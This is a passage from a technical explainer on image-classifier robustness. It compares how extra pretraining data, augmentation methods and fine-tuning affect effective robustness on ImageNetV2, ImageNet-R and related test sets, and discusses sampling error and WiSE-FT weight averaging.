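Even a perfect model might not close the whole gap. An anonymous NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper, relying on an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, argued that almost all of the gap on ImageNetV2 comes from subtle effects in how Recht and colleagues replicated ImageNet. If so, the new images are harder for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The loss a better model could avoid is then smaller than 8.6 points, and Noisy Student's 1.1 points are more than an eighth of it.

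The reviewer somewhat revised their view of the gap after the authors pointed to a study by Shankar and colleagues. It found that people are about equally accurate on the two test sets, which makes it hard to argue that most of the models' loss in accuracy is unavoidable. The dispute affects the share of the gap more than it affects ρ, because ρ compares models on the same images and the trend already accounts for whatever makes those images harder for all models.

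### Sampling error and scatter

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a model's score would change somewhat if Recht and colleagues had happened to collect a different 10,000 in the same way. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Noisy Student scores about 80.8%, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.808 \times 0.192}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0039,$$

or 0.39 percentage points. A 95% interval is about twice that on either side, ±0.8 points. The ImageNet score has an error of its own, which is smaller because the validation set has 50,000 images, but it feeds into the prediction. Adding it in widens the interval for ρ to about ±0.9. A ρ of 1.11 is therefore outside the 95% interval around zero, though not by much. Taori and colleagues draw 99.5% intervals in their plots, and for this model such an interval reaches about 1.1 points either way, which is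 the size of the gain.

By this calculation, several Instagram models are more clearly above the trend than Noisy Student. At 74% accuracy, the standard error is 0.44 points, and the hashtag-trained 32x8d network has a ρ of +1.59. For most YFCC models, however, ρ is smaller than the 95% margin, so none of these results would be convincing by itself.

But all the models took the test on the same 10,000 images, and this makes the simple calculation wrong in two opposite ways.

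It exaggerates the uncertainty because the models share part of the error. If the sample happens to contain too many hard images, all the scores and the trend fall together, so the difference between a model and the trend barely changes. Suppose two networks of about 80% accuracy are tested on the same 10,000 images and disagree on 10% of them, with one network right on 6% and the other right on 4%. The standard error of the two-point difference is about 0.32 points. It would be 0.57 points if each network were tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images.

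Models with the same training data probably do well on the same images. If the test sample happens to contain too many of those images, every model in the family moves up relative to the trend. Testing more models from the family will not reveal this error; that requires a new set of test images.

The scatter of standard models is a useful check on these calculations because it already reflects the shared images. Among standard models above 76% ImageNet accuracy, ρ ranges from −0.87 to +0.50, and the root-mean-square deviation from the trend is slightly under 0.4 points. Noisy Student's ρ of +1.11 is roughly three times that deviation. Ten of the eleven Instagram models are also above 76%, and the lowest ρ among them, +0.95, is well above the highest for any standard model. Of the five YFCC models above 76%, three fall within the standard models' range of ρ and one is just outside it, at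 +0.52.

ρ is harder to interpret for less accurate models. Without extra data, GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, has a ρ of +1.01 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and BN-Inception has +1.00 with 73.5%. So a ρ of +1.24 for a ResNet-18 trained with Flickr images is weaker evidence that the extra data helped than it would be for a network with accuracy in the 80% range. The comparison with the ordinary ResNet-18, which has a ρ of +0.46, is a better guide.

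Selection also slightly inflates the largest gains. The ResNet-152's +2.09 is the highest of 30 values, so it is likely to be high partly through luck and would probably shrink on another test set drawn in the same way. This applies less to the Instagram group's average, which does not depend on picking the highest value.

### Why eleven Instagram models are not eleven confirmations

The eleven Instagram models are not independent of one another. Four are hashtag-trained networks from Mahajan and colleagues, and the two FixResNeXt models are adjusted versions of the largest of these. The other five are student models whose teacher was also trained on Instagram hashtags. All eleven draw on photographs from one platform, and researchers at one company built them with ImageNet as the target. Treating them as independent trials with even odds of landing above the trend would put the chance of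 all eleven doing so at about 1 in 2,000, but that figure would be badly misleading.

Anything peculiar to Instagram images would affect all eleven models pretrained on them. For example, Instagram users may photograph certain objects the way the ImageNetV2 photographers did. All eleven models would then have an advantage on ImageNetV2, and we could not tell from their results whether a billion images from another source would have the same effect.

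The gain appears in networks from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 many times its size, so it does not depend on one architecture. It also appears whether a network learns to predict hashtags or a teacher model's labels. This is good evidence that these images help, but it comes from a single dataset.

The same applies to the groups that did less well. The five BiT-M models share a dataset and a training recipe, so their negative values are not five independent pieces of evidence against ImageNet-21k. Counting sources instead of models leaves five cases, which is not many for a general rule about pretraining data. Instagram has a consistent gain of about a point or more, and YFCC has a smaller gain that is also always positive. JFT and the ImageNet-21k group each contain models on both sides of the trend, and Tencent has a single model almost exactly on it.

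### Gains on other test sets

ImageNetV2 was designed to reproduce the original test set, so extra data might help least there. On ObjectNet, some of the models trained on extra data again lie above the trend in Taori and colleagues' graphs. The paper gives no ObjectNet values for individual models, though the evaluation data are in the public repository *imagenet testbed*. Among ResNet-50 variants, Taori and colleagues found that only models trained on extra data had consistently positive ρ and τ on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the single frames of the two video sets. They call the effect small and add that not every model trained on extra data shows it.

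The NeurIPS reviewer would have preferred ObjectNet to ImageNetV2 as the main example, partly because Djolonga and colleagues found that results on ObjectNet correlate least with results on the other benchmarks. A gain on ObjectNet is therefore more informative than another gain on a close copy of ImageNet. However, models also scatter more widely around the trend line on ObjectNet, so a model has to be further from the line before the gap is meaningful.

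In the consistency test on the video sets, a model must classify all of up to 20 neighbouring frames correctly, and the trend predicts this score from accuracy on single frames. Noisy Student is the only model with extra data that combines high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on this test. Its effective robustness ρ is 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust. The two test sets are small (1,109 and 2,530 images), so the 95% margins on a score can reach 2.9 and 1.9 points. Sampling error could therefore explain the gain on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but not the much larger one on YTBB-Robust. The Instagram models do not combine high accuracy with substantial effective robustness, so Noisy Student's result may come from its self-training or its noise rather than from the JFT images.

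The largest gains by far are on images other than ordinary photographs of objects. On ImageNet-R, the set of renditions that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, models trained with extra data reach values of ρ up to 29.1 points, about 14 times the best value on ImageNetV2. Several Instagram networks and Noisy Student stand out on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, though Taori and colleagues publish only a graph for ImageNet-Sketch, without individual values.

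Part of the contrast with ImageNetV2 arises because models lose more accuracy on ImageNet-R, so there is more to recover. The best model without extra data scores 57.8% on ImageNet-R, which is 7.5 points above the trend, so the trend predicts only about 50% for it. A model with the same prediction can lose at most 50 points, and a ρ of 29.1 would remove more than half of that loss. On ImageNetV2, the share removed was never above 17%, so the gains on ImageNet-R are larger even relative to the size of the loss.

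The gains on renditions are uneven, as they are on photographs. Several ResNets trained on YFCC images or on the full ImageNet-21k have a ρ near or below zero on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Some methods that use no extra data also gain more than ten points on renditions. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram photographs may include renditions of a kind that ImageNet lacks. They asked the Instagram models' developers for more information, but could not yet estimate how many renditions those models were trained on.

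## Comparison with augmentation, adversarial training and other methods

A cheaper way to look for robustness is to keep the ImageNet training set and change how the network learns from it. The testbed of Taori and colleagues has 86 networks with an intervention of this kind. These are the methods that matter most for a comparison with extra data:

- Adversarial training searches for tiny pixel changes that make the network err, then trains the network on the altered images.
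- AdvProp trains on such altered images together with the clean ones, and keeps separate normalisation statistics for the two.
- Stylized-ImageNet training uses copies of the training images that a style-transfer network has repainted in the manner of various artworks.
- AugMix distorts each training image with random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting it or reducing its range of colours.
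- DeepAugment passes each image through a network built to compress or enlarge images, while randomly changing that network's weights and internal signals, so that a distorted version comes out.
- mixup blends two training images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.

### Results on ImageNetV2

All the networks below are ResNet-50s, so the first row is the baseline for the rest. The τ values are approximate and use Andreassen and colleagues' line, as before.

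| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 | τ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13 | −0.77 | 0 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66 | +0.73 | +2.1 |
| AugMix | 77.54 | −0.53 | +1.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.82 | −0.08 | +0.3 |
| mixup | 77.47 | −0.54 | +1.8 |
| CutMix | 78.60 | −1.10 | +2.6 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.59 | +0.55 | −0.5 |
| Stylized images only | 60.18 | +1.40 | −14.7 |
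| Adversarial training, stronger version | 47.91 | +1.35 | −25.8 |
| Instagram images (SWSL) | 81.18 | +1.35 | +8.2 |

The last two rows have the same ρ, but the Instagram network is the better choice for new photographs. It classifies about 72% of the ImageNetV2 images correctly, compared with about 38% for the adversarially trained network.

This happens because adversarial training lowers this ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 28 points, which lowers the ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted by the trend from about 64% to about 36%. The network exceeds that very low prediction by 1.35 points. The network trained only on stylized images is a milder case, and a ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur is an extreme one, with a ρ of +1.30 and an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9%.

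Standard models also vary more in ρ at these accuracies. Two ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues class as standard, with about 61% on ImageNet, have a ρ of +0.94 and +0.98. So the +1.40 from training on stylized images is less remarkable than it would be for a network at 80%. The effect may still be real, since a network trained only on stylized images could well find different photographs hard than a standard network does, even though it gets far more of them wrong.

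CutMix, by contrast, has the lowest ρ in the table and the highest τ of any method without extra data. It improves accuracy on new photographs, but by slightly less than one would expect from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

DeepAugment is the only method in the table that gets a clearly positive ρ and τ without extra data. I would not put much weight on the exact size of these values, because adding AugMix, a second robustness method, lowers ρ to −0.08.

 

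The measured gain also depends on the baseline. DeepAugment raises ρ by 1.5 points over the ordinary ResNet-50, but by 0.4 points over the ordinary ResNet-50 with the highest ρ in the testbed (+0.31). Taori and colleagues conclude that DeepAugment brings no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which fits the results for DeepAugment combined with AugMix better than those for DeepAugment alone.

AdvProp has the best results among the most accurate networks. The EfficientNets trained with AdvProp also use AutoAugment, so the fair baseline is the same network trained with AutoAugment only. Higher numbers in EfficientNet names mean larger networks.

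| Network | ρ with AutoAugment | ρ with AutoAugment and AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | +0.17 | −0.25 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | +0.25 | +0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | +0.14 | +0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | +0.32 | +0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B8 | not in the testbed | +0.51 |

From B5 to B7, AdvProp adds 0.4 points of ρ on average, and τ is between about 1.1 and 1.5 points. The two smallest networks in the table lose a little instead. A gain of 0.4 points would mean little in a single pair of networks, but ρ rises in all five pairs from B3 upwards.

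Among models above 76% ImageNet accuracy, the highest ρ on ImageNetV2 for an intervention without extra data is +0.75, from EfficientNet-B6, and the lowest for an Instagram model is +0.95. Extra data from Instagram therefore beats every algorithmic method in the testbed, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. Other extra data does not always have this advantage, since the BiT-M networks and the JFT-trained ResNet-101 all have a lower ρ than the larger AdvProp networks.

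### Why Noisy Student is a poor test of extra data

Noisy Student (ρ = +1.11) usually counts as a success for JFT, but its self-training or training noise could account for part of that ρ.

The testbed has no EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet alone, so the nearest comparisons are with smaller EfficientNets. B7 has a ρ of +0.11 with RandAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen distortions, which suggests that distortion alone would not produce L2's +1.11. But AdvProp gets EfficientNet-B6 to +0.75 without JFT images, less than 0.4 points below L2. Taori and colleagues suggest studying the effect of self-training on robustness. The networks pretrained on Instagram hashtags are better evidence for the effect of data, because their training was otherwise fairly ordinary.

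### Corruptions and video frames

Most of these methods were designed to make networks robust to noise, blur or adversarial attacks rather than for ImageNetV2, and many of them succeed. Taori and colleagues tested whether this success carries over to ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 is 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it is −0.05.

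Training on one kind of altered image can do little for robustness to other shifts. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered colour saturation loses 1 point when the test images have altered saturation, while an ordinary network loses 12. On neighbouring video frames, the saturation-trained network loses 18 points and the ordinary network loses 19.

Some methods do better on video. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, training on JPEG-compressed images gives a ResNet-50 a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and training on Gaussian noise gives 3.6 and 4.0. These gains are large, but the same networks do not show them on the other natural shifts, and the accuracy trend on YTBB-Robust is loose. JPEG training may help there because YouTube video frames have been compressed.

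Adversarial training does well on ρ when the test is whether a network gives the right answer across nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s average +4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +3.9 on YTBB-Robust, which makes sense because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes in an image. However, their average τ is −8.5 and −0.7, respectively, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still gets more of the hard frames right.

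### Renditions

On ImageNet-R, the algorithmic methods come closer to matching extra data, at least on ρ. The best model with extra data has a ρ of 29.1 points, compared with 22.7 for an adversarially trained network with feature denoising (added layers that smooth the network's internal signals) and 11.2 for a ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix. The most accurate model without extra data, an AdvProp network, has a ρ of 7.5.

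The denoising network also has a positive τ of 5.7 points, so it does better on renditions than its baseline, but it is a bad choice for photographs. The testbed's two networks with feature denoising score 65.3% and 68.3% on ImageNet, and their ρ on ImageNetV2 is +0.38 and −0.11. The first, a ResNet-152, is about 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary ResNet-152.

Adversarial training does not always help on renditions either. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scored 31.4% on ImageNet-R, against 36.1% for the ordinary version. The gap between accuracy on photographs and on renditions shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because accuracy on photographs fell so much.

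Augmentation has a clearer effect. In the same experiments, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, style transfer by 5.4, DeepAugment by 6.1, and DeepAugment with AugMix by 10.7. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that ImageNet networks rely heavily on surface texture to recognise objects, and a drawing or an embroidery of a dog has the wrong texture. Augmentation that scrambles textures during training pushes the network towards other cues, such as shape. If they are right, augmentation should help much less on ImageNetV2, where the textures are the usual ones, and the testbed results match this.

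### The claim about 1,000 times more data

Hendrycks and colleagues state in their abstract that their new augmentation method "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". The claim rests on one comparison, between two versions of ResNeXt-101 32x8d on ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Read without that context, the claim contradicts the finding that extra data is the best route to robustness on natural shifts. Results on ImageNet-C are usually reported as mean corruption error, where lower is better and AlexNet's score is set to 100.

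The same networks also took other tests. The last column below comes from Taori and colleagues and the others from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.7 | 42.5 | 10.2 | −0.34 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 44.5 | 52.1 | 11.5 | +0.25 |
| Instagram hashtags | 51.7 | 75.8 | 45.4 | +1.59 |

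The claim is correct on ImageNet-C, where augmentation gives lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Its margins are widest on noise, while the hashtag-trained network is better on fog and brightness. The hashtag-trained network does better on all three natural test sets, by 24 points on ImageNet-R and 34 on ImageNet-A. Much of its lead on ImageNet-A probably comes from its higher ImageNet accuracy, since ImageNet-A scores rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues discount the ImageNet-R result because Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet's creators excluded.

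Augmentation compares better with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. For a ResNet-50, pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, a tenth of the gain from DeepAugment with AugMix. The augmented network also had a lower error on Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 naturally blurred photographs, at 51.7% against 54.8%, but with so few images that difference is about the size of the 95% margin on a single score. On ImageNet-A, the pretrained network did better, with 11.4% accuracy against 3.9% for the augmented one.

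Hendrycks and colleagues took ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the idea that robustness interventions cannot help on natural shifts. They were answering an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper, which had results on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Taori and colleagues responded in an appendix by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their testbed. They confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix has substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and pointed out that some Instagram and JFT models do better. They also found a correlation of 0.76 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R among the interventions other than adversarial training. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress on synthetic tests can carry over to a natural one, though Taori and colleagues report that it does not carry over to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

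Augmentation helped less on Hendrycks and colleagues' other new test sets. A ResNet-50 trained on storefront photographs from North America had an error of 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix lowered it to 55.4% and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting textures does little to prepare a network for that. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test pretraining on this set.

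### What each approach costs

Algorithmic methods require no additional image collection, whereas the hashtag-trained networks used almost a billion extra images. The main drawback of these methods is the added computation. DeepAugment makes two distorted copies of the training set in advance, so each epoch covers about 3.8 million images. Adversarial training is slower because each step of the search for a harmful pixel change takes another pass through the network. A ten-step search increases the computation needed for training roughly elevenfold.

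That is still little compared with pretraining on a billion images. But whoever pretrains a network first does most of the computation. Anyone can then download the networks pretrained on Instagram hashtags and benefit from the extra data with little further computation, whereas a new augmentation method requires training again. The approaches can also be combined, as in Noisy Student.

### Later comparisons

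*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods on synthetic and real-world datasets, using more than 85,000 trained models. Pretraining and augmentation both brought large gains in many cases, but the best method depended on the dataset and the type of shift. These findings favour augmentation more than the ImageNetV2 results do, and are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues found.

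Pretraining had the larger effect in a more recent comparison. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated 26 methods on eight datasets, many of them with several shifts at once. Three datasets have natural shifts: animals in camera-trap photographs, satellite images from different regions and years, and tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals. In the other five, the researchers created the shifts by choosing which images to train on. They trained most methods both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies for a ResNet-18, with four augmentation methods averaged together.

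| Training | Five datasets with created shifts (%) | Three datasets with natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| From scratch, with augmentation | 69.8 | 51.2 |
| Pretrained | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Pretrained, with augmentation | 83.7 | 68.3 |

On the natural shifts, augmentation did not improve a network trained from scratch, while pretraining added almost 8 points. Combining augmentation with pretraining added nearly 7 more. The study also included twelve methods designed for distribution shift or biased data. Without pretraining, the best of them beat the plain ResNet-18 by half a point, well within the reported margins of about two points.

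Jeon and colleagues' main finding is that simple augmentation achieves the best overall performance. They compared methods that start from the same weights, so the result does not show that augmentation is better than pretraining.

Pretraining and augmentation therefore rank in the same order in this study as on ImageNetV2, but pretraining here means ordinary ImageNet, which is the small baseline elsewhere in this literature, and the tasks are far from everyday photographs. The accuracies also correspond to relative robustness (τ) rather than effective robustness (ρ), so they don't show whether pretraining raised ρ.

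## How fine-tuning removes the gain

Taori and colleagues tested pretrained networks only after fine-tuning on ImageNet had finished. Andreassen and colleagues tested them after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Partway through fine-tuning, these networks were much further above the accuracy trend than at the end.

### Effective robustness rises and then fades

In their main experiments, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned JFT-pretrained BiT networks of several sizes on ImageNet and measured effective robustness, ρ, on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They ran a second set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built by repeating CIFAR-10's collection steps. For these experiments, they could also start from networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than CIFAR-10.

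During fine-tuning, ρ on ImageNetV2 rises from near zero to a peak, then shrinks to little or nothing. Accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 keeps rising, but late in fine-tuning the improvement on ImageNetV2 is smaller than the trend predicts from the improvement on ImageNet. A network of the same architecture trained from random weights has no such peak in ρ.

At its peak, a pretrained network is about as robust as CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet by comparing each photograph with a short caption for every class, such as "a photo of a lemon". The best CLIP model from 2021 scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2 this way. Andreassen and colleagues' logit line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so ρ is about 5.9 points, more than four times the average for the finished Instagram models.

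How much of the gain remains after fine-tuning depends on the test set. The largest JFT-pretrained BiT keeps about 1 point on ImageNetV2, similar to the better fully trained models in the testbed. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, it stays clearly above the trend, and its accuracy stops rising at around 60%. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why these two test sets behave differently.

The gain rose and fell in much the same way regardless of the learning rate, the loss function or whether the whole network was trained or only its last layer. In most of the BiT experiments, only the last layer was trained, and the rest of the network stayed as pretraining had left it. The gain must therefore have faded because of how the last layer came to use those fixed features, not because fine-tuning overwrote what the network had learned from JFT.

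Part of the peak comes from the definition of ρ. A model that lost no accuracy on ImageNetV2 would have a ρ of 2.5 points at 10% ImageNet accuracy, 13.0 at 65% and 7.7 at 90%, since those are the drops the trend predicts. Its ρ would therefore rise and then fall as its ImageNet accuracy grew. When Andreassen and colleagues divided ρ by the predicted drop, the peak disappeared, and the share of the drop the networks avoided mostly declined during fine-tuning.

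### Which data give a higher peak

All of the direct comparisons between pretraining datasets used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so they apply to ImageNetV2 only by analogy.

One experiment pretrained BiT networks on random fractions of JFT, which varied the number of images but not their source. The peak in ρ grew as the number of images rose to 32 million, about a tenth of the dataset, and then levelled off. But all the networks pretrained for the same number of steps, so those with more images saw each image fewer times. Andreassen and colleagues suspect that this caused the plateau. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about whether more images would help a network that trained for longer.

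The peak also grew from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k to JFT in the two larger architectures. The number and variety of images increase together across these datasets. Among the smallest networks, however, the one pretrained on ImageNet had the highest peak, higher even than those of larger networks pretrained on the same data. Andreassen and colleagues could not say whether this was a real effect or an accident of pretraining. Otherwise, larger networks had higher peaks on CIFAR-10.1, and so did larger JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNetV2.

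The order of the datasets matters too. A BiT network that went straight from ImageNet-21k to CIFAR-10 peaked about one point higher than one that trained on standard ImageNet in between. The extra stage added no new photographs, so the drop came from further training on a narrower set, as also happens when someone fine-tunes a pretrained network on ImageNet.

The choice of fine-tuning images also affected ρ and accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 hardest, the 5,000 easiest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images. The hard images gave the highest ρ but lower final accuracy than the random ones. The higher ρ may be because CIFAR-10.1 contains harder images than CIFAR-10, so the hard training images resemble it more closely. Hard images may also be more varied than easy ones.

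### JFT networks without any fine-tuning

CLIP differs from earlier pretrained networks in its data, its training on captions and its ability to classify images without fine-tuning. To find out how much the last difference matters, Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT-pretrained BiT without fine-tuning.

A network pretrained on JFT predicts JFT's own categories, so a hand-made map matches these categories to the ImageNet classes. The network's answer is the ImageNet class whose JFT category scores highest. The term "zero-shot" is slightly loose here, since JFT includes labelled images of many of the same objects, but the network never trains on ImageNet's examples for the task.

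BiT was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model and had about the same effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2. A network can therefore reach that level of robustness without captions. When Andreassen and colleagues used ImageNet to fit a new last layer to CLIP's features, its ρ fell to about zero. Both results suggest that much of CLIP's advantage over earlier models came from testing it without fine-tuning.

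These results do not rule out an effect of captions. CLIP and BiT differ in architecture and training images as well as in labels, and CLIP was more accurate at the same ρ. Captions might also give more robustness than JFT's categories on the same images.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that later JFT networks also lose effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet, even though their accuracy on shifted images improves. The paper covers several vision transformers (ViTs), networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The largest, ViT-22B, was pretrained on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images. The values of ρ below use the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues.

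| JFT-pretrained network | Stage | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class map | 70.7 | 62.9 | +4.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuned | 87.0 | 78.2 | +0.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | Class map | 73.9 | 66.9 | +5.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | Fine-tuned | 88.6 | 80.7 | +0.5 |
| ViT-e/14 | Class map | 76.7 | 71.0 | +6.2 |
| ViT-e/14 | Fine-tuned | 90.7 | 84.4 | +1.0 |
| ViT-22B | Class map | 78.5 | 72.5 | +5.6 |
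| ViT-22B | Fine-tuned | 90.6 | 84.4 | +1.2 |

The fine-tuned networks also used higher-resolution images, so fine-tuning is not the only change. Their ρ is also less certain, because the line was fitted to models with ImageNet accuracies no higher than 83%. But ρ fell by four or five points in all four networks, which is too much for small errors in the line to explain.

The smaller predicted drop does not explain the lost gain either, because the network also avoids a smaller share of that drop after fine-tuning. For ViT-L/16, the predicted drop falls from 12.3 to 8.3 points, and the share avoided falls from 43% to 6%.

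Most users would still prefer the fine-tuned network, because fine-tuning raises ViT-L/16's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by almost 14 points. Based on the trend, though, a model that improved this much on ImageNet should have gained nearly 19.

### A reason for caution about zero-shot gains

Andreassen and colleagues show that a model can have a high ρ without being better at unusual photographs. Their "mixed classifier" chooses at random, for each image, whether to use an accurate model's answer or a poor model's. Because the accuracy trend is curved, the mixture lies above it even if both models lie on it.

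For example, a model on the trend scores 85% on ImageNet and 75.2% on ImageNetV2. If random guesses replace 15% of its answers, its accuracies fall to about 72.3% and 64.0%. A model on the trend with 72.3% on ImageNet would score 59.7% on ImageNetV2, so the damaged model has a ρ of 4.2 points.

A faulty class map could have a similar effect. If it links an ImageNet class to the wrong JFT category, the network gets nearly all images of that class wrong in both test sets, however well it recognises the object. Unclear class names could have the same effect on CLIP. Some of the five or six points of ρ in zero-shot tests may therefore come from mismatched labels, and fine-tuning would remove that part by training the network on ImageNet's own classes. Looking at which images the networks get right is one way to check whether the gain also has other causes.

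### Which images the robust networks get right

Andreassen and colleagues compared the models' answers using dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong.

Suppose model A classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and model B classifies 750 correctly. The number of images that both classify correctly can still vary widely, as in the following invented numbers.

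| | A and B make similar mistakes | A and B make different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 660 |
| Only A right | 80 | 140 |
| Only B right | 30 | 90 |
| Neither right | 170 | 110 |
| Dominance probability | 3% | 9% |

Now suppose that a new test set has more of the images that A finds hard, and A's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Let B do as well as before on the kinds of image that A gets right, and as well as before on those that A gets wrong. If the two make similar mistakes, B's new accuracy is

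$$0.70 \times \frac{720}{800} + 0.30 \times \frac{30}{200} = 67.5\%.$$

If they make different mistakes, it is

$$0.70 \times \frac{660}{800} + 0.30 \times \frac{90}{200} \approx 71.3\%.$$

B then loses less than 4 points instead of 7.5 and overtakes A.

This is the intuition behind a theorem by Mania and Sra. They proved that models' accuracies on two test sets fall close to a line if dominance probabilities are low and patterns of agreement between models are about equally common in both test sets. Andreassen and colleagues found that the JFT-pretrained BiT at its peak and zero-shot CLIP both had higher dominance probabilities than the models in the testbed, although the condition about patterns of agreement still held. After fine-tuning, BiT's dominance probabilities looked much like those of the testbed models.

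CLIP's answers remained somewhat unusual after fine-tuning. Its average dominance probability was slightly higher than the fully fine-tuned BiT's, although its ρ was 0 and BiT's was about 1. Unusual answers are therefore not enough for a high ρ. The difference between the two networks may come from CLIP's captions, training objective or images.

Every testbed model misclassified a common set of about 2,400 ImageNet validation images, 4.8% of the total. The best JFT-pretrained BiT with high effective robustness got 237 of these right, or 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. A mixture of testbed models and random guesses would get almost none, so the gain is not merely an effect of the curved trend. The 237 images belong to 198 classes, with no more than three in any class, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern when they looked through them. They suggest that larger and more varied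 pretraining data changes which images are hard for a network.

### Failed attempts to keep the gain

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to reach high accuracy without losing ρ, all of them on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduces its accuracy on the pretraining task. The ImageNet accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fell from 69% to 39% when it was fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images back into the training, a method called replay, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%. But ρ faded just as it had without replay, even with 100 ImageNet batches for every CIFAR-10 batch. Preserving accuracy on the old task therefore didn't preserve robustness on the new one, which fits the BiT results, where ρ faded although most of the network never changed.

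They also matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes so that they could continue training the pretrained last layer instead of starting with a new, random one. This did not help, with or without replay. A small penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights did not help either, and with a large one, the network never became accurate.

They also started with all the training images and gradually dropped the easy ones, since hard images had raised ρ. This had no visible effect. Switching to hard images after the network had become accurate raised ρ but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

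### Averaging the weights

A remedy that partly works is to fine-tune the network and then average its weights with the original ones. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this method WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, the combined model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

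where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than the original. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually ruins both, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the two sets of weights.

Wortsman and colleagues mainly studied CLIP, but they also tested a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M and used a class map for its zero-shot version. The last column below is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. ρ is again calculated using the logit line.

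| Network | Version | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | +5.8 | 73.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | +1.8 | 76.9 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | Zero-shot | 72.9 | 66.1 | +5.7 | 65.3 |
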